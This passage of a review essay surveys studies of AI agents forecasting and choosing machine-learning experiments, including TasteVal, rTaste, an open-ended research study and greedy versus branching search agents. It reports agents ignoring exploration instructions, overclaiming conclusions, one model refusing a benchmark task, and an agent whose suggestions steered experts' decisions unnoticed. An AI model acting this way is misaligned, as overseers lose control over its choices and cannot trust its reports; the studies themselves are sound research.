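and *p* is the share of pairs that the judge ranks correctly. An accuracy of 67% captures 51% of the possible gain, and 79% captures 78%. These shares are close to the 42% and 70% in the main experiment. The comparison is rough, because the judge and the tasks were different and Foster and colleagues had removed near-ties from the pairs, which makes a judge look more accurate.

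### Forecasts that use past experiments

Meta's agent used only the results of its current search, but a laboratory also has results from earlier projects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such earlier results help. They gathered 2,653 records from nine research environments, representing 171,862 GPU-hours of experiments. Each environment has a starting recipe and a fixed way of scoring changes to it. Six concern pretraining, two later stages of training, and one the speed of serving a model.

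Each record describes the environment, the exact change to the code or settings, and the gain over the starting recipe. Without training Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the records, Wang and colleagues asked it to predict the gains from new changes, with and without records from the same environment in its prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains.

| Environment | Records in the prompt | Without records | With records | Best simple statistical method, same records |
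|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining a diffusion model, which fills in text gradually | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Later training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Serving speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The records helped in every environment, and the language model used them better than either statistical method. If the data are roughly normal, the average correlations correspond to ranking 68% of pairs correctly without records and 79% with them. Five-minute pilots produced almost the same improvement in Meta's test. This similarity suggests that a good archive could replace some pilot experiments, though the two studies used different tasks.

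Past results also improved predictions more than extra reasoning did. In the first environment, Claude Opus 5 without records reached a correlation of 0.61 at its lowest reasoning setting and at most 0.65 at any other. With records, it reached 0.89 at the lowest setting. Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models there, and the worst with records (0.64) did slightly better than the best without (0.62).

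Records from one project can help predict results in another. Wang and colleagues gave 244 records from four pretraining environments to Claude Opus 5 and asked it about a fifth, for which it had no records. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, although in two of the five environments the improvement was within the margin of error.

Predicting a result only from similar past experiments can fail when those experiments started from a different recipe. In one environment, Nanochat, the starting recipe already used the Muon optimizer. A statistical method that copied the results of the most similar past changes predicted that a variant of Muon would help, because the variant had usually helped recipes without Muon. Instead, the variant hurt performance by almost exactly the amount that Claude Opus 5 had predicted without any records of past experiments.

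A laboratory mostly cares about the few experiments at the top of the ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore had each method pick three changes out of 16 and measured how far the best pick fell short of the best change available. In the first environment, random picks fell short by a loss of 0.0132 bits per byte of text on average, Claude Opus 5 without records by 0.0028, and Claude Opus 5 with records by 0.0007.

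Most of that improvement came from the model's general knowledge. The records removed another 0.0021, less than half the change of about 0.005 that comes from retraining the same starting recipe with a different seed. In a longer test of eight rounds with three picks each, in the same environment, the best change found was 16% better when the model started with records from that environment and 12% better with records from others. That test replayed experiments with known results, as most benchmarks of self-driving laboratories do.

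Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6.30, roughly 5% of the cost of one typical experiment in the collection. This comparison excludes the cost of running the experiments that produced the records, which would be about $340,000 for all nine environments at $2 per GPU-hour. A laboratory that has already run the experiments for other reasons pays only for keeping good records of them.

### Forecasts about an agent's own proposals

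In the studies so far, the researchers fixed the goal and the measure, but *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let the agents choose the question. It gave six leading models seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026. Working alone or as a team, each model proposed five small experiments per paper. It set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five experiments by how much they deserved to be run. Other agents then tried to run all 415 proposals, and three language models judged the results.

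Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for forecasting the average pass rate for the other papers. The agents had read the paper's code and searched the literature, but this did not measurably improve their forecasts, since a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five proposals. The average of all six models' forecasts scored 0.179.

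The rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was also the judges' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent wrote first was the judges' favorite nearly as often. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so using the ranking could be modestly better or worse than taking the first experiment written.

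This is because agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they wrote them, and they wrote the obvious ones first. Of the experiments they wrote first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had produced separately, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth.

Kanke had no human comparison. The judges were language models that had seen the results, and two of them were also among the six models under test. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully. An agent that had to use its own compute to run its first choice might do better.

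### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, show how far even experts' opinions of an untested idea can mislead. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the projects from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the ideas before the experiments.

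| Score | People's ideas, before | Model's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than people's on every measure before the projects were carried out and lower on every measure afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of people's ideas, which mostly held steady except for the overall score. The final lead for people's ideas is less certain because, with 43 projects, it is not statistically significant. Scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases, and the model ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to become the less exciting projects.

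Before an idea was tested, reviewers often scored it as if it would succeed. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing baselines, weak metrics and high compute needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the ideas, tended to propose expensive studies with human raters, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring in six projects. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so today's models may write ideas that succeed more often when tested.

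### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies used different baselines. Foster and colleagues compared their model with a random choice among the candidates. Kanke's agents also beat random choice, with first choices that matched the judges' favorite almost twice as often as random picks would. But they did no better than a harder baseline, which was always choosing the experiment they had written first. Meta's agent wrote its 15 candidates independently, so their order carried no information. Kanke's agents wrote five in sequence and put the obvious experiment first, so they had already made much of the choice while writing the list.

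The forecasting tasks also differed. Meta's agent and the research environments had a fixed measure, and every candidate was a change to the same program or recipe. A forecaster only had to predict which change would score higher, so many of its errors cancelled out, as they do when a proxy ranks datasets. Kanke's agents had to compare experiments on different questions, and their success depended on what the judges found valuable. A high chance of passing the threshold is a good reason to choose a recipe, but it doesn't make an experiment informative. Even so, the agents' first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%.

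The studies also differed in what past results the models could use. Wen and colleagues' model was barely better than chance until it had studied thousands of earlier outcomes, and Claude Opus 5 improved greatly once it could read records from the same environment. When Zhao and colleagues asked models to extend loss curves, adding the curves of similar past runs also reduced the error. Kanke's agents had a new paper and the published literature, but no collection of small experiments with known outcomes. Such a collection might improve their forecasts.

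An archive also reflects how its experiments were chosen. Foster and colleagues warn that their 1,000 pairs came from searches that gave programs with good early scores more chances to improve. If a laboratory runs only the experiments that its forecaster rates highly, it will collect few records of good ideas that the forecaster rates poorly.

Forecasts could look better than they are if the model was trained on the published results, because it can recall those answers but not the result of a new idea. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by including in each test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and by letting the search program find only earlier papers. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training and test sets, but the two sets covered the same years, so the original 8-billion-parameter model may have been trained on text about some of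 the test ideas. They report that the trained model's skill carried over to newer papers in other fields and to Wen and colleagues' test set.

Wang and colleagues ran their own experiments and removed close copies of each test change from the records of other environments. But their starting recipes build on public projects, and researchers have published a lot about changes such as swapping the optimizer. Knowing that literature is a legitimate advantage in a lab that tests familiar changes, but it helps much less with ideas nobody has tried. Kanke chose very recent papers so the agents would find little follow-up work to repeat.

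The best evidence on unpublished ideas is still a small test by Wen and colleagues, who also ran their system on 35 ideas that researchers had carried out but never released. The ideas apparently came from Si's project, and some were written by AI. The system's accuracy was 63.6%, against 77% on published pairs. The drop could come from leakage, a difference in subject or the small sample.

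## AI agents choosing their own experiments under a compute budget

Besides forecasting results, an agent with a compute budget has to decide how much compute to use on each test, judge whether a result is more than noise, abandon ideas that aren't working and come up with others. In 2026 several groups gave agents a research problem and a fixed compute budget and recorded how well they handled the whole process.

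### How TasteVal separates choosing from coding

Most tests of research agents measure experiment design and coding together, so an agent that designs good experiments but codes them badly gets a poor score, as does a good coder with poor ideas. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) separates the two skills. The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who describes experiments in words, reads the reports and decides what to run next. A Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 processor and reports the measurements. The Researcher never sees the code. The Coder must not suggest experiments or interpret results, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

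Two more AI systems enforce this division. One rejects experiment descriptions that dictate code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other checks the Coder's reports for advice and scores on the test data. The Researcher sees only validation scores during a run, but the test score counts at the end.

Each run lasts until the Researcher has used 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours have passed, whichever comes first. Only the hours when the H100 is busy count toward the 40, so thinking doesn't use up the compute budget. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and may cancel it partway.

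The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, modeling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to keep solutions out of training data, but they published one unused task. In that task, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a small model on them. The score is the loss averaged over the nine languages, so Zulu, with about 12 million tokens in the pool, counts as much as Chinese, with 1.47 billion. A natural first experiment gives each language an equal share and repeats the Zulu text until its share is full. The Researcher must then decide whether to spend the next few GPU-hours on filtering the text, changing the shares or repeating less.

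For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to study the relevant literature, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. This baseline is demanding because the best attempt usually benefits from luck as well as skill, while each model's result is an average over six runs per task. But it doesn't show what an expert could do with an AI assistant, which many researchers now use.

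### How the compute multiplier works

A run's compute multiplier compares the compute that the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the final score of whichever run did worse, and *C*(*s*) is the compute a run had used when it first reached that score. The worse run counts as having used its whole budget. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert uses all 40, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model had finished with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

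The multiplier is a geometric mean across runs and tasks, so a run twice as efficient as the expert and one half as efficient average to 1. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half as many processors would match the expert in the same time, because a longer sequence of experiments leaves more chances to learn from earlier results than a larger batch does.

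A direct comparison with experts works only for models near expert level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, however weak it is. A model that passes the expert's final score gets credit for how soon it did so but not for any further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure each model against whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Anthropic's Opus 5.0) is closest in date, then convert the result into expert units. They estimate the conversion rates from models they can measure against both of two neighboring references. These rates vary up to ninefold between tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

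### Faster than the best expert, but only slightly better at the end

The table gives results for some of the 20 models. The final score is scaled so that a weak starting solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments canceled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.55 |
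| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.14 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 | 23.1 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 | 37.2 | 0.21 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 | 22.5 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0.00 |

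Opus 5.5's multiplier means matching the best expert's final score in about 17 GPU-hours instead of 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the processor, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. It is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its multiplier barely changes when all models are compared on the other seven.

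The multiplier rose about eightfold between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. They are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure, because an unusual task affects all the models in much the same way. The date of the change is less certain. When they resampled the data, the change fell on GPT-5.2's release in 48% of cases and mostly on a nearby release in the rest.

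Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. They have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Opus 5.5 ended only 14% above the best expert. The two measures probably differ because scores rise slowly late in a run. A model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, just as a small difference in training loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. The compute multiplier is the right guide for a laboratory that needs to reach a known level of performance with as little compute as possible. For a laboratory that wants the best recipe 40 GPU-hours can produce, the gain from using the newest model has been much smaller.

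### Weaknesses behind the high scores

Models handle seed noise worse than experts do. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. Later they discarded any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas experts usually tested one change at a time. It seldom stopped an experiment early except for a bug, and it canceled less than 3% of the experiments it proposed, while the best experts canceled about 11%.

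Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed about half the gap in forecasting error, based on 1,173 experiments in 120 runs. A model predicted each experiment's validation score from the experiment's description and the earlier experiments and scores in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average absolute change in score between consecutive experiments earlier in that run. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and seed noise would leave even a perfect forecaster with at least 0.21, so the halfway point is about 0.41.

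Forecast errors have fallen by only about 0.05 a year since 2024. If that continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Such slow progress makes it unlikely that better forecasting explains much of the recent jump in efficiency, although forecast error isn't comparable with the compute multiplier.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, as tuned (an existing recipe with adjusted settings), composed (a new combination of published parts), modified (with at least one part substantially changed) or invented (with at least one new part). It classified none as invented, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best tenth of runs. Most submissions were tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5, and most were composed in runs above it. The experts' submissions included no inventions either: 20% were tuned, 72% composed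 and 8% modified. A good combination of known methods may simply work best within forty hours on one processor, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether models can invent.

Models also did worse without a clear score to aim at. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote a version in which the Researcher had no validation data and didn't know how the Coder would score its work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so we don't know how much worse they would have done without it. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often chose public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data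 often predicted the real score poorly.

### What TasteVal leaves out

The tasks differ from work at a large AI company in ways that probably favor the models. Each experiment runs on one processor, scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the score is not very noisy. A laboratory testing a change for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has to use a proxy, which may be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn's Researchers never had to judge whether a result would hold at a larger scale, which is one of the hardest parts of choosing experiments for a final run.

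Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so a Researcher had to decide how to lower the loss on nine languages but not whether that was worth doing. Because experiments ran one at a time, the Researcher never had to divide a cluster among competing ideas or choose a varied batch to run in parallel.

The results may also understate what models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to tune the software around the models, and they think a model allowed to spend as much as an expert costs could do considerably better. Because the tasks are secret, outside researchers can't check how representative they are. Several forecasts of AI progress already depend on estimates of this kind of skill, so the benchmark's eight tasks could heavily influence them.

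### Two open questions and two rejected papers

TasteVal's Researchers always had a score to improve, but much of AI research starts from a question without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. An agent based on Opus 4.8 had to answer the question and write its own paper. It had six days, $3,000 for the language model, and separate credit for GPUs. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

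One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect, without access to the correct answers, when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them poorly, using small datasets that they had written by hand or generated artificially, and dropped ideas after weak results. The agent with the first question planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

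A calculation shows how little a weak test can rule out. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose each of six independent ideas has a 30% chance of working. The agent tries each on a dataset so small that a good idea passes only 40% of the time, while a bad one passes 10% of the time. If an idea fails, the chance that it works falls only to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 22\%$$

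If all six ideas fail their tests, there is still a 78% chance that at least one of them works. A researcher with more than 100 hours left should retest the most promising ideas on better data before concluding that nothing works.

The agents had the resources to do this. One used just over a third of its language-model budget and the other about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had been told to use what remained. Leaving a budget unspent is sensible if no remaining experiment is worth running. But the AI reviewers in the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach.

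Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush in the same way in trial runs, so they required at least 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing. A second AI system could waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed too early.

To check whether the model or its software caused the problem, the researchers gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding program. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, using all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing different hypotheses before it scaled up a single candidate. It found a dataset with a real change over time, which the Opus agent had rarely used, but its paper had no original contribution either.

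The study covers only two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's researchers had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had six days, while the human work they were compared with took months. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the study. Even so, the written reviews describe faults that more time alone would not have fixed, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that the experiments could not support.

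### Why the same model did well on one test and badly on the other

Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts, but it also wrote both rejected papers. Three differences between the tests probably explain most of the contrast.

On TasteVal, the model could tell whether an idea had worked from the validation score, which came from a large enough dataset with little noise. In the open-ended study, the agent had to build the test as well as the idea, and it built poor tests. The version of TasteVal with hidden scoring has a milder form of this problem, and there too the multipliers roughly halved.

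TasteVal also continued each run until the processor or clock budget ran out, so a model could not stop early and leave half of it unused. TasteVal's tasks rewarded new combinations of known methods, while a reviewer for a leading conference expects something more original. Each of these differences would make Opus 4.8 look better on TasteVal, but the two studies can't show how much each one contributed.

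### Karpathy's loop of small experiments

The simplest agents have even fewer choices. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which one agent repeatedly improves the training code for a small language model. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai et al., 2026) describes the loop. The agent reads a plan, edits a single file, trains the model for a fixed time and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

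This design avoids most of the difficulties in choosing experiments. Every run uses the same small amount of compute, so the agent doesn't have to decide how much to give each idea. Every result is judged by one number, and the agent only has to think of the next change. The design works because each run is so short that a bad choice wastes little compute.

The loop's main weakness is that it treats every lower loss as an improvement. Suppose that an agent tries 100 changes, none of which does anything, and that the scores differ only by seed noise. Counting the starting recipe as the first run, the *k*th run has a chance of 1/*k* of setting a new record. The agent will therefore keep, on average,

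$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

useless changes. Rerunning the starting recipe and the final one with a few new seeds would expose the mistake for a small share of the compute. Most of the kept changes would do no harm, but they make the code more complicated and may interact badly with later ones.

The greedy rule can also get stuck because it undoes each of two changes that help only when made together, such as the changes to the learning rate and normalization layer in the ablation example.

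### Greedy search against broader search

More elaborate agents try to escape such traps by keeping several lines of work open. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches in *FML-bench*. Their six agents used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, and differed only in how they chose what to try next. Each agent worked on 18 machine learning tasks, such as protecting private data or learning new classes without forgetting old ones, starting from a published method. It could run 100 experiments per task, each taking at most 40 minutes on one GPU. Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 324 runs.

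Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts with Karpathy's loop and switches to several parallel branches once the score stops improving. Improvement in the table is the gain over the published method divided by the difference between the worst and best possible scores.

| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement | Pairwise comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy loop, then several branches when progress stalls | 0.208 | 58.6% |
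| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree of programs, guided by a written journal | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy loop | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Tree of programs, improving the best and repairing failures | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Population of programs that evolves | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Batch of ideas, each pursued separately | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances new and proven branches by formula | 0.132 | 28.4% |

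Autoresearch, the simplest agent, nearly tied with the best of the elaborate ones. It gained 0.575 on a privacy task, where AIRA gained 0.011, but only 0.003 on a task about learning from unlabeled images, where The AI Scientist v2 gained 0.113. Zou and colleagues argue that greedy search does well where many small changes help, and that broader search does better where most changes fail and progress requires a different approach. A laboratory usually doesn't know in advance which kind of task it has, so a sensible default is to start with greedy search and switch to broader search when progress stalls.

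The evidence for AdaptiveSearch itself is weak. Its lead over autoresearch is 0.016, and attempts at the same task by the same agent often differed by far more than that. Zou and colleagues also designed it after seeing how the other agents had done on these 18 tasks, then tested it on those same tasks.

Their analysis of what predicts success has a similar problem. Agents that improved on the published method sooner tended to finish with higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final gain), while token use and running time did not predict the final gain. But these correlations pool all 18 tasks, which differ widely in how much improvement is possible. On one task, every agent gained at least 0.79, and on another, none gained more than 0.014. If early gains only indicate an easy task, a slow start is no reason to stop an agent. The AI Scientist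 v2 was on average the slowest to find its first improvement, yet it finished ahead of the other five original agents and made about 30% of its gains in the second half of its budget.

### Making the remaining budget part of the rule

An agent with a large budget can afford to explore, and one that has nearly run out should concentrate on its best idea. Yu and colleagues built this principle into PrimeScientist, which keeps a tree of written research plans. One AI system drafts plans and revises them in light of results, and another carries out the plan that the search rule selects. The rule picks among branches at random, with probabilities proportional to

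$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right)$$

where *Q* is the average score of the plans tested in a branch and *r* is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.8 and another 0.4. At the start, α is 1 and the better branch gets two-thirds of the picks. With half the budget left, α is 2 and it gets 80%. With a tenth left, it gets 99.9%.

PrimeScientist and an autoresearch-style loop each had 1.5 million tokens per task. On 12 tasks of rediscovering published findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and the loop 0.702, with PrimeScientist using 13 attempts per task to the loop's 27. Without the task with the largest gain, the averages were 0.753 and 0.727. On eight programming tasks, PrimeScientist scored 0.482 and the loop 0.443, but the whole advantage came from one puzzle that the loop failed to solve. Each method won two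 of the four data-science competitions.

The scoring rule itself made some difference. On eight tasks, PrimeScientist averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always taking the best branch and 0.546 for picking at random. These averages come from one search per task, and random picking scored highest on two of the eight. In a second comparison, with a smaller model and two or three searches per task, the rule again had the highest average but was best on only three of six tasks.

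These results may not carry over to a laboratory short of GPUs. Yu and colleagues limited tokens, not processor time, and did not match the methods on GPU-hours. PrimeScientist needed fewer attempts, but its saving in compute could be larger or smaller than its saving in attempts. In the rediscovery tasks, the system also received a score for how closely each attempt's conclusions agreed with the published ones. Such a score shows which branch of a search is closer to the truth, but it is not available in real research.

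Still, PrimeScientist addresses a weakness that Kirgis and colleagues observed: agents in the open-ended study could see their budgets but spent too much or too little. PrimeScientist's search rule adjusts automatically as the tokens run out, so the agent that carries out a plan doesn't have to manage the overall budget.

### Good choosers when someone else supplies the test

Weak coding isn't the main reason agents choose experiments poorly. In the open-ended study, the agents debugged GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help on the research itself, although most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the connection more directly by having a single Opus 4.8 agent both choose and code the experiments. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 when the two roles were separate, a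 difference well within the noise. The single agent launched about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score.

More thinking may help. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write 200,000 tokens before it could idle while an experiment ran. With this requirement, it often made numerical predictions before experiments and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run. It also canceled experiments more often, as the human experts did. Its compute efficiency rose by 38%, though the interval for the gain (0.86 to 2.18 times) includes no improvement, and its total cost rose by 53%. The trade could still be worthwhile when GPU-hours are scarce and tokens are not.

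When the metric is fixed and the model is small, the best agents now choose the next experiment about as well as strong experts, or better, at a small fraction of the cost. They do this mostly by combining known methods well. They are much worse at deciding what would be good evidence, which includes picking the data, repeating runs to measure noise, and recognizing when a failed test was too weak to rule out an idea. Those decisions are harder to score. Similarly, Kanke's agents were better at forecasting the results of their experiments than at ranking the experiments.

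Laboratories can handle some of these weaknesses with software. A scheduler could run the baseline on several seeds before accepting an agent's first idea, and could mark an idea as failed only after a test large enough to detect the expected gain. The scheduler would have to enforce these rules itself rather than rely on instructions to the agents, because the agents in the open-ended study acknowledged their instructions about exploration early on and later ignored them.

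## Whether people or AI systems will choose the experiments

On small, well-defined problems, the newest models choose experiments about as well as strong experts, but AI companies say people still make the main decisions about what to study and what to scale up. Researchers call the skill behind these decisions research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn divide it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Their TasteVal benchmark covers only the last two, which they call experimental taste.

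### Who decides now

In September 2026 OpenAI stated that people set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. It had just announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028. Pachocki expects that "a whole research lab in a data center" will one day exist, according to The Decoder, but he still wants people to set its goals.

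OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account in November. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher claimed to have a better sense than agents of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

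According to Infobae, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while pretraining researchers had worked out some ideas for the newer model with the company's coding agent. One pretraining researcher said that the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. People often remember shared ideas as their own, so these accounts may understate the agents' contribution. They also describe where ideas came from, and a person could still have decided which ones got compute.

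In a separate poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. This is strong evidence that agents are useful, but engineers mostly carry out research that someone else has chosen.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an external pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Kanke's *rTaste* cites it as finding that the companies did not rely on agents for research agendas or budgets. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, before agent use at OpenAI rose sharply.

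Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. According to Infobae, "led" means that the model can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and none of the measured tasks ran without human involvement. Someone still wrote the instruction, so the figure is weak evidence about who chose the work. METR later spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. So agents can speed up research considerably while people still choose its direction.

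### Taking an agent's advice without noticing

A person who approves every experiment still leaves the choice to an agent if she nearly always accepts its suggestions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial to measure how often experts accept an agent's suggestions. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another) to analyze a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to keep a policy. Four decisions in the analysis and the final recommendation each had two defensible options. A coin flip settled which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants didn't know about the coin flip.

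Participants went with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance would give 50%. The agent's opinion on the final recommendation moved people by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's four earlier opinions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, against 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent had mostly settled the outcome before participants reached the final question. More than half of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

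OpenAI's measure of planning would miss this kind of influence, because it counts the tokens agents write. An agent that summarizes 20 finished runs and calls three promising has made much of the choice in a few words. A laboratory could test its own researchers by having agents recommend one of two comparable experiments at random and recording how often the researchers follow the recommendation. Researchers with a scarce budget of their own might disagree with agents more often than the trial's participants did, but nobody has shown that.

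### Why AI systems might take over the choice

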